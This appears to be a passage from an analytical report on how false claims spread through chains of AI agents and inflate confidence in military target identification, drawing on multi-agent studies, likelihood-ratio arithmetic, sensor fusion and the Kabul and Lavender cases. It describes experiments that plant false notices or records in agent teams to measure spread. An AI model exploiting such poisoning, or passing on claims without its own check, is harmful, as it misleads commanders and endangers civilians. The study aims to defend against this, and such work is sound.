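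So the agents did not accept every claim they read, but they were more likely to accept one that appeared authoritative, even though the researchers had added no evidence for it. An entry in an official target database appears authoritative by default. Agents would therefore probably treat the depot record more like the authoritative messages than the bare ones, though nobody has published a test with such a database. Xie and colleagues do not name the language model that ran their agents, so it is hard to judge whether a newer model would have been more resistant.

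### Where the error starts and how the agents connect

In the two frameworks with a coordinator, the researchers gave the same false notice either to the coordinator or to one of the workers. The infection rate reached 100% in both frameworks when the notice started with the coordinator, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started with a worker. The coordinator's output goes to all the other agents, while a worker's error reaches them only if the coordinator adopts it.

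An agent can be in the coordinator's position without having the title. In the depot chain, the first agent only searches a database, but its choice of building sets the task of every later agent. An examiner would therefore learn more about the danger of an error from a diagram of which agents read whose output than from a list of job titles.

#### A model of the spread

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those used for infectious diseases. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one message of an agent that already has it. The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim again in a given round. Then

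sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over all the agents whose messages agent i reads. The first part of the sum covers an agent that already has the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't yet have it and adopts it from at least one of its sources.

At the start few agents have the claim, so all the probabilities are small. The expression in square brackets is then roughly β times the sum of the sⱼ, and the number of agents with the claim is multiplied in each round by about

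1 − δ + βρ

Here ρ is the connectivity of the group (mathematicians call it the spectral radius of the matrix that records who reads whom). The claim spreads if this factor is greater than 1, which means

βρ > δ

The claim grows when transmission times connectivity, ρ, exceeds correction. If n agents all read one another, ρ is n − 1. If a coordinator exchanges messages with k workers who do not read each other's, ρ is √k, because the claim goes out to k workers in one round and comes back to a single coordinator in the next. It therefore multiplies by k over two rounds, or by an average of √k per round.

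For a LangGraph team without added safeguards, the researchers estimated β = 0.42 and δ = 0.08. With one coordinator and three workers, ρ = √3 ≈ 1.73, so

βρ ≈ 0.42 × 1.73 ≈ 0.73

The claim spreads at a rate of 0.73 per round, about nine times the correction rate of 0.08, so its reach initially grows by a factor of 1 − 0.08 + 0.73 = 1.65 per round. To stop this growth, an agent that had adopted the claim would need to drop it with a probability of at least 73% in each round. In an AutoGen team of four agents who all read one another, each message was less likely to pass the claim on (β = 0.26), but each agent's messages reached three others, so the rate of spread was slightly higher, at 0.26 × 3 = 0.78.

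#### Where the model falls short

The growth condition does not apply to a strict one-way chain. Nothing returns to an earlier agent in such a chain, so ρ is 0 and the condition is never met, yet the claim still passes down the line. A simpler calculation works better here. From runs with a four-agent LangChain team, Xie and colleagues estimated a transmission rate of 0.985. Over three handovers, this gives

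0.985³ ≈ 0.96

The final result was in fact wrong in 96% of those runs. This is only a consistency check, because the researchers had fitted the rate to the same runs. At that rate, a claim would still survive eight handovers 89% of the time. The growth condition matters again if agents send work back for revision or write to a shared file they all read.

The model also understates how much it matters where an error starts. The table below applies the LangGraph rates to a coordinator and three workers and gives the expected share of agents that have the claim.

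| Round | Error starts at the coordinator | Error starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 55% | 34% |
| 2 | 68% | 46% |
| 3 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 79% | 68% |

In the model, the two cases are only 11 points apart after four rounds, whereas the experiment found rates of 100% and 9.7%. The rates come from different runs and the measures may not match exactly, but a gap this wide suggests the model is missing something. The model gives a message the same effect in both directions. In practice, workers receive the coordinator's messages as instructions to follow, while the coordinator receives theirs as results to assess. Claims that seemed authoritative had a stronger effect, which is consistent with this explanation.

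The evidence for the model is moderate. Xie and colleagues first fitted it to the spread of a meaningless codeword among five agents, where its curves were typically off by 3 to 7 percentage points. But each curve had only four data points and the model had two adjustable rates, so a close fit was not hard to achieve. With false claims instead of a codeword, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points. The researchers call the growth condition a heuristic and do not offer it as a calibrated forecast of risk. Designers can use it to identify the three quantities they can change: how readily agents adopt claims, how many outputs each agent reads, and how often something makes an agent drop a claim.

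### The same questions with and without an error

If a chain of agents gives a wrong answer after someone plants an error, it might have given a wrong answer anyway. To check for this, a paired-run design runs the same question twice with the same models, instructions and connections, changing only the planted error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *From Local Errors to System Failures* to compare what each agent received and produced in the two runs.

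They distinguished between whether the planted error changed an agent's output and whether it made the output worse. Suppose a building is really a shop. If the clean run labels it a barracks and the altered run labels it a depot, the planted error has changed the identification without adding to the number of wrong ones. A tester who counted only right and wrong answers would miss that the error had reached the agent's output.

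Pairing does not remove chance entirely, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Two runs can therefore differ even when nobody has planted an error. Yu and colleagues set this randomness to zero when they measured how individual agents responded. A tester who cannot do that can first compare two clean runs to see how much they differ.

The main experiment used questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers used each of three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters, to run six arrangements of agents: a fixed sequence, parallel answers with a vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback, and a mesh in which the agents exchange messages freely. They gave the same factual error either to all the agents that received the shared input or to a single agent.

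When all the agents received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model and averaged over the six arrangements. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The shared error reduced accuracy more in every combination of model and arrangement.

When all the agents in a chain consult one database, an error in it can reach every agent. If the second agent looks up a building to get its outline and the third looks it up to describe its function, both find the words "ammunition depot". They agree because they read the same record, and a fourth or fifth agent that used it would agree too. When the error reaches only one agent, the others still have the correct text, and their answers can outvote or correct the false one. The Belgrade reviewers faced a shared error, because their databases and their no-strike list had the same outdated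 address.

The arrangement of the agents also made a large difference. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, but the feedback loop's only from 34% to 28%. Two arrangements with nearly the same accuracy on clean input can therefore respond very differently to a false record, and a buyer who sees only the clean scores would miss this difference. The results cover one model on one set of questions, so they do not establish that feedback loops are safer in general.

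A stronger model did not solve the problem either. The largest model had the highest accuracy on clean input in every arrangement, yet its teams lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. This may be partly because it had more correct answers to lose.

#### Why one planted error can do so little or so much

Yu and colleagues measured something different from Xie and colleagues, who planted an error in one agent and saw it reach nearly all of them, so the two results need not conflict. Xie and colleagues counted agents that used the false claim, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and an agent can use a false detail and still answer correctly. The smaller Qwen models also gave many wrong answers on clean input, and a planted error cannot reduce accuracy on a question the team already gets wrong.

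The more important difference is probably what the other agents could read. When Yu and colleagues altered one agent's input, the shared text that the others received stayed correct. In the other experiment, the outdated notice entered through a trusted agent at the start of the work, and the later agents may have had nothing that contradicted it.

The depot example has features of both cases. The error starts at one agent, as in the milder case, but if the later agents read only that agent's entry or go back to the same database, they all work from the same false input. The number of agents that made a mistake is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. An examiner needs to know how many of the later agents received information about the building from a different source.

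#### Tracing the error back

Paired runs can also help find the agent where an error began. The agent whose output changes most between the two runs may only be passing on an error it received. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate how much of each agent's decline comes from the agents before it, subtract that part, and look for the largest remainder.

A test of this method disabled the first agent in a team, so that it returned a placeholder instead of an answer. The method identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked at each agent's change separately, and the rate of false alarms fell from 23% to 5%. A plausible misidentification is a much subtler fault than a placeholder, so the method might trace it less often. The method also needs a run without the error for comparison. After a real strike, investigators would have to produce one by correcting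 the suspect record and running the chain again with the same software.

The same measurements can predict how strongly a team will react to an error. Yu and colleagues estimate how much of a change in its input each agent passes on, multiply these estimates along every path from the planted error to the final answer, and add up the results. Their predictions ranked the test conditions well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 (1 would be a perfect ranking). The predictions of effect size were less reliable, especially on other subjects. Another language model scored the changes, so its mistakes also affect the results.

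### When later agents correct an error

Other experiments found that later agents remove many errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. In these runs they tracked unsupported claims that the models produced on their own, rather than planted errors. Each agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written.

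In the three-agent chains, the score for unsupported claims, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the last. Agents corrected 35% of the individual claims tracked from one agent to the next, weakened another 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Most of the remaining claims disappeared from the text.

This is evidence against the idea that errors always grow, but the order of the models may explain part of the improvement. The average score reported for GPT-5.3 exactly matches the average for the first position in the chain, and the score for Llama-3-70B matches that for the third. The main runs therefore appear to have used the models in a fixed order, starting with the one that made the most unsupported claims and ending with the one that made the fewest. In that order, the score would probably fall even if the last model wrote its own answer from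 scratch.

A separate comparison in the paper put GPT-5.3 last. The final score was about 0.33, still below the 0.42 GPT-5.3 had when it came first. A little over half of the improvement therefore seems to come from several agents working in turn, and the rest from the choice of the last model.

The correction also reduced factual accuracy in the three-agent chains from 0.789 to 0.769, because the agents sometimes deleted or altered true statements. In a target package, such a deletion could remove the only record of when somebody last saw the site in use. The section on reading the package covers the related problem of doubts that disappear between messages.

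The arrangement of the agents also affects error correction. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o lost when some of their agents were made faulty. Accuracy dropped by 5.5% in teams with a higher-level agent above the others, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. These models are now old, so the ranking is more useful than the exact figures.

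Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the higher-level agent, which receives answers from several agents that worked on the same sub-task and can detect when one differs. This fits the low figures that Xie and colleagues found when an error started with a worker. But if three agents looked up the same building in the same database, their answers would match, and the higher-level agent would have no difference to detect. The depot chain has no such comparison, because it is linear and each agent does a different task.

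Huang and colleagues also found that, over a long exchange, some of the agents set up to make mistakes began to follow other agents' requests to fix them. This kind of correction requires an agent that has spotted the mistake and a channel for sending its objection back. In a one-way chain, the third agent could flag a doubt in the package, but the first agent would never receive it.

Discussion among agents can amplify an error instead of correcting it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports an experiment in which six agents exchanged answers over five rounds, on 1,317 questions from two public collections, one of which targets common misconceptions. Without safeguards, the amplification factor for false claims was 1.34, where values above 1 mean growth. The reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology, was 1.08, just above the threshold of 1 at which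 false claims sustain themselves. In networks where a few agents had most of the connections, the two figures rose to 1.45 and 1.21.

Jamshidi attributes this growth to repetition. An agent sees the same claim in several other agents' messages and treats their agreement as support, even though they may all have taken it from one source. In the *Hallucination Cascade* chains, by contrast, each agent wrote once and a different model revised its text. The two papers also used different questions and scores, so it's unclear which of these differences explains why errors grew in Jamshidi's study and shrank in *Hallucination Cascade*.

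### From quiz questions to buildings

Most of these experiments used question answering, data analysis or calculation, and none involved identifying a target. Applying their findings to targeting is an inference, and there are reasons to expect either worse or better results there.

The main reason to expect worse results here is that the agents have less information with which to correct an error. A model that reads a false statement about DNA can draw on thousands of training texts that contradict it, but there are no such texts about the building at the edge of the town. Jamshidi and colleagues found the lowest scores for unsupported claims in photosynthesis and DNA, and the highest in black holes and the Roman Empire. They suggest that models do better where the facts are well established and easy to verify. If they are right, identifying what a rented warehouse is currently used for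 is close to the worst case. Unlike a mathematics problem, a database entry also doesn't contain everything needed to check it.

The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for disagreement. Somebody who asks a quiz question wants to know the answer, so an agent that contradicts an earlier one is still doing its job. An agent told to draft a strike package has to fill in a format that may have no field for "this may not be a depot". Designers could add one, along with an instruction to stop when the evidence of the site's function is old. The experiments described here did not test whether agents would use such a field reliably.

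But a real chain may contain evidence that the experiments left out. Agents could have access to recent images, intercepted calls and reports from people on the ground, some of which might contradict the record. People also read the output at certain points, and someone who knows the town might recognise the building. None of the four research teams included human reviewers in the runs described here, so their figures don't measure how often a planner or an intelligence analyst would catch the error. Xie and colleagues found that the longer a correction took, the more false material accumulated in the file, so a late reviewer would have more pages to correct.

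Further evidence helps only if an agent has the task of looking at it. In the depot example, the second agent has a recent satellite image, which may show a queue of people at the loading bay if it was taken on a Friday. The agent was instructed to find the depot, so it compares the building's outline with the one on file, reports a match and passes on the coordinates. The package that reaches the commander does not mention any queue.

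## Counting the evidence behind the stated confidence

By the time the package on the invented depot reaches the commander, the database record and the outputs of four agents all label the building an ammunition depot, so the package might state very high confidence. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how much new evidence each agent contributed, which an examiner can estimate with a short calculation.

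### What one source is worth

The likelihood ratio used earlier to match records can be calculated for any observation. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose half the buildings of this type in the district are ammunition depots, and the record came from a source who reports "depot" for 90% of real depots and 10% of other buildings. A "depot" report from this source has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

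To apply it, an examiner converts the starting probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and multiplies:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A report from the source raises even odds that a building is a depot to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Counting buildings gives the same answer. Among 50 depots and 50 other buildings, the source reports 45 of the depots and mistakes 5 of the other buildings for depots, so 45 of its 50 reports are right.

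The starting odds matter as much as the source. If only one building in ten were a depot, the same report would raise the odds of a depot from 1:9 to 1:1, leaving a 50% chance that the building was something else.

The age of the record also matters. If 3% of buildings change use each year, the invented rate used earlier, a building has about a 69% chance of keeping its use for twelve years. A record that was 90% reliable when the analyst wrote it is then only about 62% reliable today (0.90 × 0.69), ignoring the small chance that some other building has since become a depot. For simplicity, the next calculations leave out age and start from 90%.

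Now suppose that the four agents each confirm the record. If each made its own observation of the building, as reliable as the original source and with unrelated errors, each would multiply the odds by 9:

1 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 59,049

The chance that the building isn't a depot would fall to 1 in 59,050. But if all four agents only read the record, they would confirm it whether it was true or false. Each confirmation would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance of error would stay at 1 in 10. The package could show one record and four confirmations in either case.

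### Steps that copy some of the time

Most real steps probably fall between these two cases. An agent or analyst may repeat the record on most days and look at a recent image on others. Let c be the probability that the agent or analyst at a given step copies the claim they receive. Otherwise, they look at a new image, with the same 90% and 10% rates as before.

If the building is a depot, the step confirms it with probability c + 0.9(1 − c). If it isn't, the step still confirms it with probability c + 0.1(1 − c), because copying produces a confirmation either way. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation is therefore

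(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

The table starts from the record's 90% and adds four confirmations from steps of the same kind.

| Chance of copying, c | Ratio of one confirmation | Probability after four | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99.998% | 1 in 59,050 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 98.8% | 1 in 81 |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 95.8% | 1 in 24 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 92.7% | 1 in 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 |

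Four steps that each copy half the time provide about as much evidence as one independent source, since 1.73 to the fourth power is about 8.9. If they copy 90% of the time (c = 0.9), all four raise the probability only from 90% to about 93%.

Even occasional copying makes a step's confirmation much weaker evidence. A step that copies one time in ten confirms 91% of true claims, compared with 90% for a step that always checks independently, but it also confirms 19% of false ones, compared with 10%. The ratio of the two rates falls from 9 to 4.8.

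An examiner can calculate an upper limit on a confirmation's ratio without knowing c. The limit is 1 divided by the share of false claims that the step confirms. If an agent accepts 80% of the wrong labels it receives, its agreement has a ratio of at most 1.25, however well it performs on correct labels. If a supplier reports only how often an agent agrees with correct records, the examiner can't calculate this limit.

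Nobody has published a value of c for a military chain. In Xie and colleagues' main experiment, the planted notice spread almost completely, which would correspond to a c close to 1, but the agents were not asked to check anything like a building.

#### Why an objection counts for more

Copying weakens confirmations but not objections. An objection can arise only when a step assesses the building afresh, which happens with probability 1 − c. The probability of an objection is therefore 0.1(1 − c) if the building is a depot and 0.9(1 − c) if it isn't. The factor (1 − c) cancels, so an objection has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 at every value of c below 1.

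Suppose that c is 0.9, three agents confirm the record and the fourth objects. The odds are 9 × 1.09³ × 1/9, or about 1.3 to 1, which is a probability of 56%. The objection cancels nearly all the confidence that the record supplied. A system that tallied votes would count four statements for "depot" and one against, and might treat the objection as noise.

Each of the four steps confirms a false record 91% of the time, so a wrong identification would pass all four 69% of the time (0.91⁴). If every step always made its own independent check, only 1 in 10,000 wrong identifications would pass.

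The formula also assumes that the fresh looks are independent. If all four agents examine the same blurred satellite image, they may make the same mistake, and their four looks should count as roughly one. Running the agents on different language models does not guarantee independence, because different models can share errors.

### Telling evidence from agreement

An examiner can test any step by asking whether its result could have been different if the identification were wrong. The table applies this test to observations an agent or analyst might make at the depot, using invented probabilities.

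| Observation | If it is a depot | If it is a food wholesaler's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outline matches the one on file | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Lorries stand at the loading bay | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |
| Armed guards stand at the gate | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| People queue at the bay on a Friday | 1% | 60% | 1/60 |
| Nobody queues there on a Friday | 99% | 40% | 2.5 |

The lorries are consistent with a busy depot, and a package might well mention them. But they are slightly more likely at a food wholesaler's, so they count a little against the identification. The guards would be real evidence for a depot, because a food business seldom has them.

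The Friday queue would reduce the odds from 9:1 to 9:60, leaving a 13% probability that the building is a depot. A Friday image without a queue would support the record. On a Tuesday, nobody would queue at either kind of building, so the absence of a queue would have a ratio of 1. The value of an agent's look at an image can therefore depend on the day of the week it was taken, which an examiner can check only if the file gives the image's date.

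The outline match is evidence about the building's location, because the outline would probably have been different if the coordinates had led to the house next door. Its likelihood ratio for the building's function is 1, so the second agent's work can justify more confidence in the location but not in the function. If a package gives one overall confidence for "ammunition depot at these coordinates", good evidence for the location can hide the lack of evidence for the function.

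A step counts as evidence only if it has information that would differ if the claim were false and is allowed to report the difference. The second agent may have an image of the queue, but its task is only to find a matching outline, so its output would be the same with or without a queue. The European reviewers who compared the Belgrade coordinates with a database could have reported a mismatch, but the coordinates and the database entry had the same origin, so they would have matched even if the building was wrong.

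A human reviewer's agreement should also count as evidence only if the reviewer had information that could have contradicted the identification. For example, a vetting agency's agreement adds evidence if the agency had intercepted calls that could have placed the man in another city. An abstention under the Joint Staff's rule is correctly counted as a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the probability that the identification is right unchanged.

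### Double counting in sensor fusion

Engineers have studied this problem for decades in sensor fusion, which combines several position estimates into one. Suppose two drones each report a lorry's position with a typical error of 10 metres (one standard deviation). If their errors are independent, they partly cancel when the software averages the two reports. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, falls from 100 to 50, so the typical error falls to √50, or about 7.1 metres.

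If the second drone only relays the first drone's estimate, the two errors are identical and averaging doesn't reduce them. The averaged position is still typically off by 10 metres, but software that assumes independence will report an error of 7.1 metres. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives the same example with variances of 1 and 0.5 and calls the smaller figure unjustified because the copy added no independent information.

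Two estimates can share an error even when neither is simply a copy of the other. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, identify three causes. Two trackers may have received the same earlier information, or their sensors may suffer the same interference. They may also predict the object's motion in the same way, so when the lorry swerves, both predictions miss in the same direction. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which presents a design for tracking objects at sea with several drones, adds that drones may watch the same scene and relay one another's reports.

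The middle case works much like the partly copying agent. Suppose that each drone combines its own measurement with one older position that both received, and that all three of these inputs have a variance of 200. Engineers add up information, defined as 1 divided by the variance, when inputs are independent. Each drone's estimate then has information of 1/200 + 1/200 = 1/100, which is again an error of 10 metres. Adding the two drones' estimates as if they were independent gives

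1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, or 7.1 metres

But this sum counts the older position twice. The correct total is

1/200 + 1/200 + 1/200 = 3/200, or 8.2 metres

#### How overconfidence blocks new evidence

Double counting also makes a tracker slow to correct its errors. The software weights each new measurement by comparing its variance with that of the current estimate. If both variances are 100 square metres, each gets half the weight. If the software has counted the current estimate five times, the calculated variance wrongly falls to 20 (an error of 4.5 metres), and the new measurement gets only a sixth of the weight. A new measurement 18 metres away then moves the estimate by 3 metres instead of 9.

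Forsling and colleagues show the effect in a simulation of a road junction. A lorry and a car both follow a white van and repeatedly exchange their estimates of its position. When the software treated these estimates as independent, it performed fairly well at first, but as the double counting built up, its stated confidence in the van's course grew too high. When the van turned left, the estimate overshot the turn. The researchers consider this typical, though they ran only one simulated example.

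The same thing happens with an identity claim. If the package lists the four copied confirmations of the depot as independent, the odds that the site is a depot are 59,049 to 1. A photograph of the Friday queue, with a likelihood ratio of 1/60, reduces them to 984 to 1, which is still a probability of 99.9%. Starting from the record alone, the same photograph reduces the probability to 13%. A commander who receives the inflated figure could see the photograph, do the arithmetic correctly, and still approve the strike.

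#### Covariance intersection and its cost

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a method called covariance intersection for combining estimates when nobody knows how far their errors overlap. The software gives the two estimates weights w and 1 − w, which add up to 1. For positions x₁ and x₂ along one line, with variances V₁ and V₂, the combined variance V and position x are

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

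x = V × (w x₁/V₁ + (1 − w) x₂/V₂)

Ordinary fusion uses the same formulas with both weights set to 1, so it counts shared information twice. Weights that add up to 1 count it only once. The software picks the w that makes the combined error smallest.

With two 10-metre estimates, every choice of w gives a variance of 100, so the stated error stays at 10 metres. If one estimate along a line is more precise than the other, the method keeps that one. The method improves overall precision when each estimate is more precise in a different direction. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 1 metre north to south and 10 metres east to west, and a second sensor has these figures reversed. With w at one half, the combined error is 1.4 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 1.0 metre, which would be right only if the errors were independent.

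Covariance intersection can understate the precision that the evidence supports. If the two 10-metre estimates are independent, their average is accurate to 7.1 metres, but the method still gives 10 metres. *State Estimation* (2026) describes its results as pessimistic because it cannot exploit independent information. Forsling and colleagues report a proof that no tighter bound is possible when the overlap is completely unknown. In the example with the shared older position, however, a record of which measurements went into each estimate would let an engineer count that position once and claim 8.2 metres.

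Covariance intersection guarantees only that the combined estimate does not overstate its precision, and only if the errors of the separate estimates are not understated. It can't detect that an analyst has located the wrong building. If two accurate fixes had both been on the Chinese embassy, combining them would have produced another accurate fix on the embassy. Overlap between estimates can also come from sources other than live sensors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, includes reused maps among the cases where engineers should not assume independence.

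A similar rule can keep the stated confidence in an identity from being inflated. The examiner traces each supporting statement to the observation it came from, treats all statements from one observation as a single source, and multiplies only the ratios of separate sources. When the file doesn't show where a statement came from, the cautious choice is to leave it out of the product. As with covariance intersection, the drawback is that a file with poor records may contain real corroboration that the examiner can't safely count.

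### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members, and intelligence reports warned of another attack. Analysts had followed a white Toyota Corolla driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for about eight hours, believing the car was part of an attack planned by the Afghan branch of the Islamic State (ISIS-K).

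Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people in his investigation of the strike. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no criminal negligence. His full report is classified, so outsiders know the evidence mainly from press conferences.

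General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, described the drive that September in a briefing that CNN (2021) broadcast. Two men got out of the Corolla at a compound and received a bag from a third man. At 9:05 the car picked up another man, who was carrying a bag. At 9:35 it reached a compound where, as the military later learned, the aid group Nutrition and Education International had an office. At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs.

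Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Said considered the analysts' initial interest in the car reasonable, because intelligence connected it with particular locations. In his account, confirmation bias then led them to see Ahmadi's behaviour as suspicious. For example, the handover of a computer bag seemed suspicious because the airport bomber had used one.

That reasoning considers only half of the likelihood ratio. A bomber may well carry a computer bag, but so do many people on their way to an office. If, to use invented figures, 60% of attackers and 50% of men driving colleagues to work would hand over a bag at some point, seeing a handover has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The analysts needed both rates, but the airport bombing was evidence only about attackers.

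The observations were not independent either. If Ahmadi was an aid worker driving colleagues to their office, that one fact would explain the passengers, the bags and the stop at the compound, and the second bag would be hardly more surprising than the first. Multiplying together a separate ratio for each stop and each bag would therefore count one ordinary working day several times.

Long surveillance adds another difficulty, because it produces many events and analysts notice the ones that fit. Suppose they watch an innocent driver do 60 things, such as stopping, loading something or speaking to someone, and that each has a 5% chance of resembling preparation for an attack. The chance that at least one does is

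1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The expected number is three. Even six or more would occur in about 8% of such drives. Said pointed out that the analysts were tracking several vehicles at once, which he offered as a reason to understand their mistake. It also made a mistake more likely. If they had watched ten innocent cars, the chance that at least one would show six or more suspicious events would be about 56%. (This treats the events as independent, whereas in an ordinary working day they tend to come in groups, so long runs of them would be more common still.)

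An analyst could have asked what would be different if the car belonged to an aid worker, and then looked for it. The name of the organisation at the 9:35 stop would have been such evidence. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the surveillance video also showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, and that no one watching noticed. The child's presence bore directly on the decision to fire, though it didn't prove who the driver was.

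Roque reports in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that Said traced the failure to an earlier point than the misread bags, when the intelligence was connected to one particular house and car. In this report's terms, that was the upstream error, and the eight hours of surveillance added many confirmations with ratios close to 1.

Sources disagree about how far the case can be generalised. Said repeatedly described the strike as unique because of the time pressure and the level of threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises wider questions about how the drone programme identifies people. The arithmetic supports that argument to the extent that other strikes rely on the same kind of observation. Time pressure can explain why nobody checked, but watching ordinary acts for longer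 doesn't make them better evidence.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants whom it could target (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*). His sources, anonymous intelligence officers, put the system's error rate at about 10%, which would mean about 1,000 people wrongly marked for every 10,000.

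Abraham reports that early in the war, officers had blanket approval to adopt the system's lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind them. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source said staff usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

This check could have failed if the identification was wrong, so passing it provided some evidence that the identification was right. If the militants in question were all men, the check would have caught every case where the system had marked a woman. How strong the evidence was depends on what share of the wrongly marked people were men. Suppose that 95% were. A marked person then passes with certainty if the identification is right and with a probability of 95% if it is wrong, a ratio of 1.05. Passing would raise the probability that the identification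 is right from 90% to 90.5%, and the check would remove one in twenty of the wrong names.

If half of the wrongly marked people had been women, the ratio would have been 2 and the probability would have risen to about 95%. But a system that learns from the records of known militants would probably mark mostly men, and the check could not distinguish a militant from his neighbour, his brother or another man with a similar name. What the officer looked for matters more than how long the check took, because spending five minutes confirming that the person was male would have given the same ratio.

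In an April 2024 statement disputing the report, the Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law.

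The two accounts disagree about what happened between the list and the strike. An independent examination could have had a high likelihood ratio, while the reported check's would have been close to 1. The military's statement describes what its directives require, whereas Abraham's sources described what they said officers did. Outsiders don't have the case records to settle the difference, which could show how many of the marked people analysts rejected, and why. If analysts rejected about a tenth of the names after consulting other intelligence, they were probably finding many of the errors. If nearly all the people they rejected were women, the examination added little more evidence than Abraham's sources claimed.

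### A model's score and its accuracy

The calculations so far have taken 90% to mean that nine identifications in ten are right. In a target package, the number may instead be a score from a recognition model, and a score of 0.90 has that meaning only if the model is well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the identifications it scores at about 0.90 are correct, and likewise for other scores.

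In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described a test of an experimental program whose stated confidence far exceeded its accuracy. The program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. The Air Force then tested it on detecting several missiles, using data from another sensor almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its stated confidence was 90%.

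This old result from an experimental program shows how large an error a later step can make by treating a score as a probability, though it does not show how accurate today's recognition models are. A score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and an accuracy of 25% to odds of 1 to 3, so the score overstated the odds by a factor of 27. An agent that copies "0.90" into a target package repeats that overstatement, and the number is no more accurate after three more agents quote it.

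Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The article also quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, who explains that a program trained mostly on images from one angle may fail on images from another. Armed forces can't easily collect the missing images, because an opponent's missiles are much harder to photograph from many angles than pedestrians and streetlights are.

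A tester can check calibration by collecting cases where the truth is known by other means, grouping them by the model's score, and counting how many the model got right in each group. Out of 100 cases scored at 0.90, a calibrated model should get about 90 right, give or take 3, so a result of 25 would clearly show overconfidence. The test cases have to resemble the model's actual work in sensor, angle, weather and type of object. The program in the Air Force test might have looked well calibrated on images from its first sensor.

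Calibration test sets need a realistic share of true targets. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the objects are missiles, so a score of 0.90 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If the same model scans a region where only one object in a hundred is a missile, the odds that an object scoring 0.90 is a missile are 1/99 × 9, or 1 to 11. The model still displays 0.90, but only about 8% of the objects with that score are missiles.

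## Reading the target package and the approval request

A model's score can change meaning on its way into a target package. The words that describe the identification change too, because whoever drafts the package has to make it short enough for a commander to read. If the record behind the identification was doubtful, the drafter may first cut the details that showed the doubt.

### Four versions of one record

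Suppose the database entry for the invented depot is based on a source note. The table shows what happens to that note in the summary, the package and the approval request that the agents write.

| Version | Wording | What the step loses |
|---|---|---|
| Source note | "Assessed as ammunition depot. One local source. Imagery eight years old. Commercial storage not ruled out." | Nothing yet |
| Agent summary | "Assessed as an ammunition depot from source reporting and satellite imagery." | The date, the rival explanation and the fact that there was only one local source |
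| Package field | "Function: ammunition depot. Supporting sources: 2." | The degree of doubt ("assessed") and the kind of source |
| Approval request | "Request approval to strike the confirmed depot supplying the brigade." | The source count, the last pointer to any evidence |

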